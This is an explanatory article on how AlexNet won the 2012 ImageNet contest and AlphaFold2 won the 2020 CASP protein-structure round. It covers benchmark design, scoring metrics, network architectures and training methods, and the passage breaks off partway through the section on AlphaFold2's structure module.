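# AlexNet and AlphaFold2: how two benchmark results changed their fields, and what they showed about AI progress

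## What were the two contests and how did they score entries?

AlexNet and AlphaFold2 are machine-learning systems, each known mainly for one contest result. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) by about ten percentage points. In this yearly contest, computer programs named the objects in photographs. AlphaFold2, from the London company DeepMind, won the 2020 round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), in which programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. Its accuracy was close to that of laboratory experiments. People who disagree about how fast AI is advancing have cited both results, some as signs of general progress and others as successes on one narrow test.

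Both contests are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare methods on fixed tasks with shared data and a scoring rule. Any argument based on a benchmark score depends on where the test items came from and what counted as a right answer, and the two contests differ on both points.

### The common task framework

ILSVRC and CASP both follow a way of organising research now called the common task framework. *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech-recognition researcher, traces the framework to a dispute over research funding. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" and complained that researchers built elaborate systems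 that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything solid from the failures.

Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, led a group there that found a way to test speech recognition by experiment. The group fixed the training data, the test data and a formula that computed the score automatically, then used them to compare algorithms. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and extended the method to competitions between research groups. The programme produced TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each, which Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, count among the oldest benchmark datasets. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in 1988. Many researchers complained at first, and Liberman reports that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in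 kindergarten. But funders could now watch error rates fall, and a newcomer could enter the field with little more than the shared data and an idea.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of such a benchmark: a stated problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking. The separation matters most because a program can memorise its training examples, so it has to succeed on new ones to show that it learned something more general. Hardt and Recht found what may be the first use of this idea, from around 1960. Woody Bledsoe took 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers, trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. It got about 60 per cent of the characters wrong.

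A team that tries a hundred variants of its system on the same test set and keeps the best one has partly fitted its system to that test set, even if no variant trained on it. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned about this in a 1973 textbook, under the name "training on the testing data". An organiser can prevent most of this by keeping the test answers secret and announcing scores only at the end.

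### ImageNet and ILSVRC

ImageNet is a database of over 14 million labelled photographs. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it at Princeton in 2007, when most vision researchers used far smaller collections. Her own previous one held 9,000 images in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she wanted the new dataset to cover about as many kinds of object as the average person recognises, which one estimate put at about 30,000, but a mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far.

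Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "whippet" is below "dog" and "dog" is below "animal". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team then searched for pictures of each category by sending its synonyms to several image search engines. Because a search engine returns only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, the team also added words from the parent category ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

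Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that a team of undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check the pictures. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid tasks, cut this to two years, and about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Each worker saw the definition of a category with a batch of candidate pictures, and marked the ones that showed the object. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for categories that people disagreed about more. A Burmese cat might need five votes, and a cat far fewer. To set the number of votes for each category, the team first showed a sample of its pictures to at least ten workers and measured how much they agreed.

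By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, about 650 per category. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. They counted a label as correct if the object it named was in the picture. Other objects could be there too, which complicated the scoring.

ILSVRC, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used a small part of ImageNet. The organisers picked 1,000 categories that didn't contain one another, so "whippet" could be a category only if "dog" was not. The 2012 contest had 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per category. Entrants also got 50,000 validation images for tuning their systems and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. PASCAL VOC, the contest ILSVRC was modelled on, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010. A result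 reported "on ImageNet" usually refers to the 1,000-category set from 2012.

Those 1,000 categories are an odd sample of the visible world. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of them with dog breeds to test whether systems could make fine distinctions, bringing the total to 120 breeds. Hardt and Recht count only three categories of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

The scoring rule had to cope with the fact that each image carries one label but may show several things. The organisers' solution was top-5 error. A system gives five guesses for each image, and the image counts as a mistake only if the correct label is not among them:

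top-5 error = images whose label is missing from the five guesses ÷ all test images

In a photograph of a strawberry next to an apple, the annotators might label only the strawberry. A system that guesses apple, strawberry, fig, lemon and orange would be marked right, although its first guess does not match the label. A system that guesses apple, fig, lemon, orange and banana would be marked wrong, although the photograph does contain an apple. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would produce a top-5 error of 99.5 per cent.

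Five guesses also help a system that cannot quite tell one terrier from another, so top-5 error is a lenient measure of the fine distinctions that the dog breeds were included to test. The organisers tried two stricter alternatives. Top-1 error counted only the first guess, and the other measure penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more heavily than mistaking one breed for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

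### How image recognition worked before 2012

The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages, and only the second did much learning from the labels.

In the first stage, a hand-designed procedure turned the pixels into a list of numbers called features. One standard procedure, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), records how strongly the brightness changes in each of several directions within small patches of the image. Another, local binary patterns, records whether each pixel's neighbors are lighter or darker than it is. A photograph yields thousands of these patch descriptions, so a further step pooled them into one long list for the whole image. A popular pooling method, the Fisher vector, records how the image's patches differ statistically from patches in general.

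The second stage was a simple classifier, typically a linear support vector machine. For each category, it multiplied every number in the list by a weight and added up the results to get a score. Training found weights that separated, say, strawberries from everything else. The classifier could use only what the first stage had measured, so adding labelled photographs could not recover useful information that SIFT had discarded.

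The NEC team won in 2010 with a top-5 error of about 28 per cent, feeding SIFT and local binary patterns into a support vector machine. The XRCE team won in 2011 with an error of about 26 per cent, feeding compressed Fisher-type features into linear support vector machines. After these two years of results, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for the algorithms of the day.

### Proteins and the Protein Data Bank

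A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. In the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms is its structure. Biologists want to know the structure because what a protein does depends largely on its shape.

In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed, by letting an unfolded protein refold, that a protein's amino acid sequence encodes its folded structure. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes important exceptions. So a computer could in principle work out the structure from the sequence. But trying the possible shapes one by one is hopeless, because a chain of 100 amino acids searching at random would need about 10<sup>52</sup> years, while most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

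The alternative is to find the structure by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. The other main methods are nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen samples with electrons. According to DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020), a single structure can take years of trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars. Some proteins, such as those in cell membranes, are very difficult to crystallise.

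Protein sequences are easier to obtain than structures. Genes specify the order of a protein's amino acids, so researchers can work out the sequence from an organism's DNA. By 2020 the main public database of sequences held about 180 million, while the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures, held about 170,000, fewer than one per thousand sequences. A prediction method that worked could fill in some of the missing structures, and its designers could use those in the PDB as examples to learn from.

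### A round of CASP

Such a method is hard to test because a published structure might have influenced it, openly or by accident. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994 to avoid this problem, and it has run every two years since.

To start a round, the organisers ask laboratories to offer proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet released. A laboratory can offer one by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the PDB, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. The organisers then publish only the protein's sequence. Research groups typically have three weeks to return predicted structures, and fully automatic servers have 72 hours, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021). Once the experimental structures are in, independent assessors compare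 the predictions with them. The rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026) bar assessors from competing in the part they judge and forbid entrants to contact them directly.

In the 2020 round, CASP14, 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions across all categories. For the main category, the structures of single proteins, the organisers divided the targets into 96 units for scoring. Many of these were domains, parts of a protein that fold more or less on their own. The organisers sorted the units into four classes by how closely each resembled a protein of known structure. Units in the easiest class had a close relative in the PDB that a modeller could use as a template. Those in the hardest class, free-modelling targets, had no detectable relative there, and in earlier rounds scores had dropped sharply towards that end of the scale. Bouatta and colleagues point out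 that a new PDB structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

### GDT_TS and the threshold of 90

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". An assessor's program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart the two versions of each alpha-carbon lie. (The alpha-carbon is the central carbon atom of an amino acid, and there is one for every link in the chain.) The unit is the ångström (Å), a tenth of a nanometre, which is roughly the width of an atom. McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022), in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, define GDT_TS as the average over four cutoffs:

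GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4

where P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of alpha-carbons within 1 Å of their true positions, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If a prediction places 80 per cent of them within 1 Å, 92 per cent within 2 Å, 98 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, its score is (80 + 92 + 98 + 100) ÷ 4 = 92.5. Good predictions lose most of their points at the strictest cutoff, as this one does.

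The traditional measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, so a few large errors can dominate the result. For example, one model of a 100-amino-acid protein might have 90 amino acids exactly right and a loose tail of ten that is 20 Å out of place, while another has every atom 6.3 Å out of place. With the structures laid over each other in this way, both models have a root-mean-square deviation of about 6.3 Å. Their GDT_TS values are 90 and 25, which is much closer to how a biologist would judge them.

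The score ignores side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and are involved in much of the protein's chemistry, so assessors look at other measures too. Because some targets are harder than others, CASP also ranks groups by Z-scores, which measure how far a group's prediction scores above the average for the same target.

A perfect 100 is not a realistic goal because the experimental structure used as the answer contains errors. Packing a protein into a crystal can also push parts of it into positions they would not take up in a cell. According to DeepMind, Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. CASP's press release on the results, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), explains that above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as expected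 from experimental error and from small stretches of the protein that can settle in more than one way.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues also use past rounds to argue that about 90 is roughly the highest score to expect. In a plot of the best scores against difficulty, the lines for earlier rounds all start at about 90 for the easiest targets. That argument seems weaker, since the plateau could equally have been the limit of the older prediction methods, and the 2020 line started at about 95. Bouatta and colleagues set the bar for experimental accuracy above 95, and treat 90 as the point where a prediction gets the atomic details right. So 90 is a reasonable convention, and a claim that a prediction "matches experiment" depends partly on which convention the speaker has in mind.

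### Where the test items came from

The contests differ most in their test items. ILSVRC took its training images straight from ImageNet. For validation and testing, the organisers gathered new photographs using the same kinds of queries, search engines and voting, then divided them at random between the two sets. An ILSVRC score therefore estimates how often a system would err on more pictures of the same kind. With 100,000 test images, the estimate is precise. For a system with a 25 per cent error rate, chance in the choice of images would typically shift the figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the statistical guarantee, as Freiesleben and Zezulka set it out, covers only new examples from the same distribution as the test data, so it does not extend to photographs from other sources.

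CASP uses whatever protein structures laboratories are finishing that season and are willing to share, rather than a random sample. Nobody can tune a system to the answers, because they are not yet public, some do not yet exist, and every round brings new ones (ILSVRC kept the same test images from 2012 to 2014). Entrants also face nearly the same problem as a biologist who has a protein's sequence but not its structure. The drawback is that the test is small, 96 units against ILSVRC's 100,000 images. The 2020 round also mostly tested proteins that crystallise, because X-ray crystallography, the method behind most of the PDB, supplied 42 of the round's 52 experimental structures.

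## How did AlexNet win the 2012 ImageNet contest?

The winning top-5 error in ILSVRC was 28.2 per cent in 2010, 25.8 per cent in 2011 and 15.3 per cent in 2012. The 2012 winners, who entered as SuperVision, were Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network was later named AlexNet, after Krizhevsky.

The runner-up, the University of Tokyo's ISI team, had an error of 26.2 per cent. In the official results from ImageNet (2012), the next three teams had errors between 27.0 and 29.6 per cent. All four used versions of the older two-stage method, with hand-designed features and a simple classifier, and they had little left to gain from adjusting it. ISI submitted four entries that combined its classifiers in different ways, and the best was only 0.8 percentage points better than the worst. SuperVision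 also won the contest's second task, in which programs had to name the object and draw a box around it. Its error was 33.5 per cent, against 50.0 per cent for the runner-up, a team from Oxford.

The categories changed from year to year, so the yearly figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2010 test images, whose labels were public by 2012, allow a cleaner comparison. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent on those images in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that describes the network. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2 per cent, and the best method published since then had 25.7. The margin was just as wide on the 2012 images, whose labels were secret.

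### Why some sources give 16.4 per cent

SuperVision submitted two entries to the classification task, and neither was a single network. Each averaged the probabilities from several networks, which helps because separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes. The paper gives these top-5 errors for the 2012 contest:

| System | Training images | Validation error | Test error | Contest entry |
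| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | Contest images only | 18.2% | Not reported | None |
| Average of five networks | Contest images only | 16.4% | 16.4% | SuperVision's second entry |
| One network with an extra layer | All of ImageNet, then contest images | 16.6% | Not reported | None |
| Average of seven networks | Five as in row two, two as in row three | 15.4% | 15.3% | The winning entry |

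The extra images came from the full ImageNet release of autumn 2011. The team first trained a network on all of the release's categories, then continued training it on the contest's 1,000 categories. A single network pre-trained this way had an error rate 1.6 points lower, though the extra layer may account for some of the difference.

The lowest error in the contest was 15.3 per cent, and the lowest using only the supplied images was 16.4 per cent. The second figure is fairer for comparing methods, and it reduces the lead over ISI from 10.9 points to 9.8. The organisers also used it in their slides for the results workshop, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), which plot the year's best error as 0.16. The team found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points, so a single network would have scored about 18.2 per cent and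 still won, eight points ahead of ISI.

An old draft of the paper's abstract, still on the conference's website, gives an error rate of 18.9 per cent for the 2010 images instead of the final 17.0.

### An image's path through the network

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. The team shrank each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, cut out the central square and subtracted the average value of each pixel over the training set. The team did no other preparation, so the network's input was just the red, green and blue values of a patch 224 pixels wide.

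A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The total is high where the image contains the pattern the filter matches. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep (363 weights), which move across the image four pixels at a time. This produces 96 maps, each showing where one filter's pattern occurs. The second layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it can detect combinations of first-layer patterns. Each later convolutional layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it.

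Because a filter keeps the same weights everywhere, the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in every corner of the picture. This saves a great many weights. In the slides for their workshop talk, Krizhevsky and colleagues count 630 million connections between neurons but only 60 million parameters. (A neuron here is one position on one map, or one output of a fully connected layer.)

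After the first, second and fifth layers, a step called max-pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the highest value in each three-by-three block of positions. The blocks start two positions apart, so each map becomes roughly half as wide. Max-pooling also makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

| Layer | Filter size | Output | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, convolutional | 11 × 11 × 3 | 96 maps of 55 × 55 | 0.03 million |
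| 2, convolutional | 5 × 5 × 48 | 256 maps of 27 × 27 | 0.3 million |
| 3, convolutional | 3 × 3 × 256 | 384 maps of 13 × 13 | 0.9 million |
| 4, convolutional | 3 × 3 × 192 | 384 maps of 13 × 13 | 0.7 million |
| 5, convolutional | 3 × 3 × 192 | 256 maps of 13 × 13 | 0.4 million |
| 6, fully connected | – | 4,096 numbers | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | – | 4,096 numbers | 16.8 million |
| 8, fully connected | – | 1,000 scores | 4.1 million |

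The weights in the last column follow from the layer sizes and add up to 61 million, which the paper rounds to 60 million. (The published sizes contain a small slip. Filters 11 pixels wide that move four pixels at a time fit 55 times across an image of 227 pixels, not 224, unless the program padded the edges.)

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input through a weight of its own. That is why the three fully connected layers hold 96 per cent of the weights. The last one produces a score *z* for each of the 1,000 categories, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

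p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> ÷ (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>1000</sub></sup>)

The network's five guesses are the categories with the highest probabilities. For a photograph of a leopard, the only other plausible labels it produced were kinds of cat.

### How the team trained it

All the weights started as small random numbers. The program ran 128 training images at a time through the network and compared the probabilities with the correct labels. It then used backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the last layer to the first, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Each weight *w* then changed according to two formulas:

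v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg

w ← w + v

Here *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, averaged over the 128 images, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The variable *v* carries over most of the previous step, so a weight that has been moving in one direction tends to keep going. The middle term pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Practitioners usually add this term to stop a network from memorising its examples, but the team found that it also lowered the error on the training images. The learning rate started at 0.01, and the team divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, three times in all.

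Training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, or some 840,000 updates. Nobody told the network which features to look for, but its first-layer filters came to match edges at various angles and scales, along with blobs of colour. The designers of SIFT had also chosen to measure edge directions, but they made that choice by hand. AlexNet's later layers detected much more than edges and colours. The team compared images using the 4,096 numbers that layer seven produced for each one. The training images closest to a test image of a dog showed dogs, and those closest to an elephant showed elephants, in a variety of poses, although the pictures were not generally similar pixel by pixel.

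### Speed: rectified linear units and two GPUs

Each neuron passes its total through a simple function before handing it on. The standard choice had been the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which levels off at 1 for large inputs and at −1 for very negative ones. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight makes almost no difference to the output, so backpropagation gets almost no signal and learning slows down. At an input of 3, for instance, the slope of tanh is only about 0.01. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) instead:

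f(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, however large. To measure the benefit, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. With ReLUs, the network reached a training error of 25 per cent in a sixth of the iterations that tanh needed. They note that the size of the effect varies between networks, and they didn't repeat the comparison at AlexNet's full size, presumably because the tanh version would have taken weeks. Still, they ranked ReLUs as the most important of their architecture's unusual features.

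The other source of speed was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip made for video games that does many simple calculations at once. The team used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each with 512 processing units. Understanding AI estimates that the cards trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Training took five to six days, at more than 200 images a second. By that estimate, the same run on an ordinary processor would have taken over a year, and the team needed many runs to find a good design.

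A GTX 580 card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network the team wanted. So Krizhevsky put half of each convolutional layer's filters on one card and half on another, and connected the halves only at certain layers. Layer three takes input from both cards, while each half of layers two, four and five takes input only from its own card. Compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in most convolutional layers, the two-card version cut top-1 error by 1.7 percentage points and top-5 error by 1.2, and took slightly less time to train.

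The split also led the first-layer filters on one card to mostly ignore colour and those on the other to mostly respond to it. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

### Overfitting: more images and dropout

A network with 60 million parameters can easily overfit, meaning it memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. Each label, chosen from 1,000, supplies about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels supplied about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million parameters.

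One remedy was to make more images out of the existing ones. From each 256-pixel square, the program cut random 224-pixel patches and flipped some of them left to right, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph. These versions were nearly identical, so they helped much less than 2,048 new photographs would have, but without them the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The program also shifted the colours of each image at random to imitate changes in lighting, which cut top-1 error by more than a percentage point. An ordinary processor prepared the altered images while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so this did not slow training.

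At test time the team used patches again, averaging the network's probabilities over each image's four corners, its centre and the mirror images of all five. This reduced top-5 error on the 2010 test images from 18.3 to 17.0 per cent.

The second remedy, dropout, was only a few months old. For each training image, the program switched off each neuron in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. Because a neuron could not depend on particular other neurons being active, it had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of them. At test time all the neurons were on, with their outputs halved to compensate. The result approximates an average over a huge number of networks that share their weights, and it takes far less computation than training them separately.

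*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout that July and tested it on a forerunner of AlexNet. On the 2010 contest images, the forerunner's top-1 error was 48.6 per cent without dropout and 42.4 per cent with it. The best published result at the time was 45.7 per cent, so the network beat the hand-designed methods only with dropout. Dropout also doubled the training time on a single GTX 580, from two days to four.

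The 6.2-point difference reflects both dropout and the two large fully connected layers that dropout made usable. The version without dropout lacked those layers because they overfitted so badly that they made the results worse. For AlexNet itself, the team reports that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, but gives no error rate.

### How much each part contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues also removed layers to see whether the network needed its depth. Removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about two percentage points, which is a lot for such a small part of the network. They put each convolutional layer at no more than 1 per cent of the parameters, though the published sizes give about 1.5 per cent for the third. The result suggests that the number of successive steps mattered, not just the number of weights. But a network with one layer fewer would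 still have had a top-1 error of about 39.5 per cent on the 2010 images, well below the 45.7 per cent from hand-designed features.

The paper's other measurements are also modest:

| Change | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More filters, split across two GPUs | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Averaging ten patches at test time | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Scaling down a neuron's output where neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
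| Random colour shifts in training | Over 1 point | Not reported |
| Overlapping the blocks in max-pooling | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

These gains can't just be added together, because each was measured with other features in place. Even if they could, the top-5 column would total 4.0 points, less than half of the 8.7 points by which AlexNet beat the best earlier result on the 2010 images. Most of the rest probably came from learning every stage from labelled images in one large network. ReLUs, dropout and the cropped patches helped mainly by making it possible to train a network of that size, so their value is hard to express in points.

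### What was old and what was new

AlexNet's basic design was more than twenty years old. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation in 1986, and Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, used it to train convolutional networks to read handwriting. By the mid-1990s banks were using his system to process cheques. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between those networks and AlexNet, the main one being size. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

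LeCun and others had little success when they tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, and many researchers concluded that deep networks were too hard to train from random starting weights. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call that conclusion incorrect. They say the networks had lacked labelled data and computing power, and that the "essential missing ingredient" was ImageNet.

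That explanation seems mostly right, but it understates the role of the training methods. The forerunner of July 2012 already had ImageNet's images and a modern GPU, but without dropout it still did worse than systems using hand-designed features. ReLUs were also recent (Hinton and Vinod Nair had published on them in 2010). Other groups had already won smaller contests with convolutional networks trained on GPUs. AlexNet was the first to combine all of this at the scale of ImageNet, thanks in large part to Krizhevsky's fast GPU code, which he released publicly.

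The network's size depended mainly on the memory of the two GPUs and on how long Krizhevsky and colleagues were willing to train it. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

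## How did AlphaFold2 win the 2020 protein contest?

For most of CASP's history, a program could predict a protein's structure well only if a laboratory had already solved the structure of a related protein. In the first round, in 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Better search tools then found increasingly distant relatives to use as templates, and scores rose until about 2002, when overall progress largely stopped until 2016.

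As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues take a GDT_TS of 20 to mean a mostly random prediction, 50 to mean that the overall fold is right, and 70 to mean that the fold is accurate in detail as well. Bouatta and colleagues give these medians for the best group in each of three rounds:

| Round | Free-modelling targets | All targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CASP12 (2016) | About 40 | Not reported |
| CASP13 (2018), first AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
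| CASP14 (2020), AlphaFold2 | 87.0 | 92.4 |

### Why positions that mutate together are probably close

The 2018 improvement depended on a clue from evolution. Related proteins usually keep the same shape even after most of their amino acids have changed, and keeping that shape limits which changes can occur together.

Suppose that positions 12 and 47 of a protein touch when it folds. Position 12 holds lysine, which has a positive charge, and position 47 holds glutamate, which has a negative one, so they attract each other. If a mutation replaces the lysine with glutamate, the two negative charges repel and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation, from glutamate to lysine at position 47, restores the attraction. Natural selection favours the matching pairs, so the same protein in four species might look like this:

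| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Lysine (+) | Glutamate (−) | Lysine (+) |
| B | Lysine (+) | Glutamate (−) | Glutamate (−) |
| C | Glutamate (−) | Lysine (+) | Lysine (+) |
| D | Glutamate (−) | Lysine (+) | Glutamate (−) |

Positions 12 and 47 always change together, which suggests contact. Position 80 varies just as much, but independently of both. (Four species are far too few to rule out chance, so a real comparison needs many more.)

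Researchers had hoped to use such patterns since CASP began, but for years the results were poor. One difficulty is that if position 12 touches 47 and 47 touches 95, then 12 and 95 also tend to vary together, although they may be far apart. From about 2010, statistical methods that fitted all the pairs at once became much better at separating these indirect correlations from direct ones. In 2017 researchers showed that deep neural networks did better still, even for proteins with few known relatives.

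### The first AlphaFold

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program, like others of that generation, borrowed its methods from computer vision. The main paper on AlphaFold2, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021), describes this earlier approach as turning one "image", a grid of correlations between positions, into another, a grid of distances.

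A convolutional network did the conversion by estimating, for every pair of amino acids, how likely their distance was to fall into each of 64 bins between 2 and 22 Å. A separate program turned these probabilities into a score for any candidate structure, then adjusted the angles of the chain step by step to improve the score. Marcu, Tăbîrcă and Tangney (2022), in *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, describe both stages and point out some weaknesses. A convolutional filter processes neighbouring cells of the grid, but amino acids at opposite ends of a chain can affect each other. The network could also predict impossible combinations of distances, such as 5 Å from A to B, 5 Å from B to C and 20 Å from A to C. It was also trained to predict distances accurately, although these were only a step towards the structure.

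The first AlphaFold won CASP13, but Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational". It gave the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind replaced it with a completely different model for the 2020 round.

### AlphaFold2's inputs

AlphaFold2 starts from the protein's amino acid sequence. Standard programs search large databases for related sequences and line them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position, like the table of four species above. The team built one of these databases itself, and it covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. If the PDB holds structures of related proteins, AlphaFold2 can also use a few of them as templates.

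Earlier methods reduced the alignment to summary statistics, roughly one measure of correlation per pair of positions, and gave the network only those. AlphaFold2 works on the alignment itself. Soon after the contest, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi suggested in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that this way the network can learn to ignore sequences the search included by mistake, and may pick up patterns involving three or more positions at once. AlexNet had made a similar change in image recognition when it replaced hand-designed features with features learned from pixels.

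### The Evoformer

The first part of AlphaFold2, the Evoformer, keeps two tables and improves them together. One is the alignment, and the other has a cell for every pair of amino acids in the protein, so the table for a chain of 300 has 90,000 cells. Each cell of either table holds a list of numbers, which the network learns to use as a description. The tables pass through 48 blocks of the same design, each with its own weights.

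Both tables are updated with a technique from language processing called attention, which lets the network combine information from any two positions, however far apart. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what information would be useful here), a key (what kind of information this position has) and a value (the information itself). Within one row of the alignment, position *i* gives position *j* the weight

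a<sub>ij</sub> = softmax<sub>j</sub>(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> ÷ √c + b<sub>ij</sub>)

where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *c* their length. Softmax makes the weights for each *i* add up to one. Position *i* then receives an average of all the values, with these weights. The term *b*<sub>ij</sub> comes from the pair table. If that table already suggests that positions 12 and 47 touch, the network can give the pair more weight when it reads the alignment.

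Information also flows the other way. To update the cell for positions *i* and *j*, the network multiplies the numbers in column *i* of the alignment by those in column *j*, row by row, and adds up the products. With just the charges from the four-species example, positions 12 and 47 give (−1) + (−1) + (−1) + (−1) = −4, while positions 12 and 80 give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The real network multiplies learned numbers instead of charges, so it can learn its own measure of correlation. Earlier networks did such a calculation only once, but the Evoformer repeats it in every block.

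The pair table also has to make geometric sense. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using triangles. To update the pair A–C, it goes through every possible third amino acid B and combines the cells for A–B and B–C. This makes rules like the 11 Å limit easy to learn, though it doesn't enforce them.

### The structure module

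The second part of AlphaFold2 uses the tables to build a structure. It treats each amino acid's piece of backbone as a rigid object with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and AlphaFold2 moves and turns them over several steps. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains.

During these steps the pieces do not have to form a connected chain. This is physically wrong, but it lets the module correct all regions at once. In a connected chain, a small turn in the middle swings everything beyond it, so correcting one region can spoil another. Training later penalises broken links, and a conventional physics program repairs the few that remain.

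The module uses a form of attention that accounts for where the pieces are in space. Jumper and colleagues designed it so that rotating or moving the whole protein does not change the calculation. Otherwise, the network would have had to learn from examples that a rotated or moved protein is still the same protein.

To measure the error in training, the program lays one predicted piece exactly over its true counterpart and measures how far every atom then is from its true position. It repeats this for every piece and averages the results:

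error = average over all *k* and *i* of min(d<sub>ki</sub>, d<sub>max</sub>)

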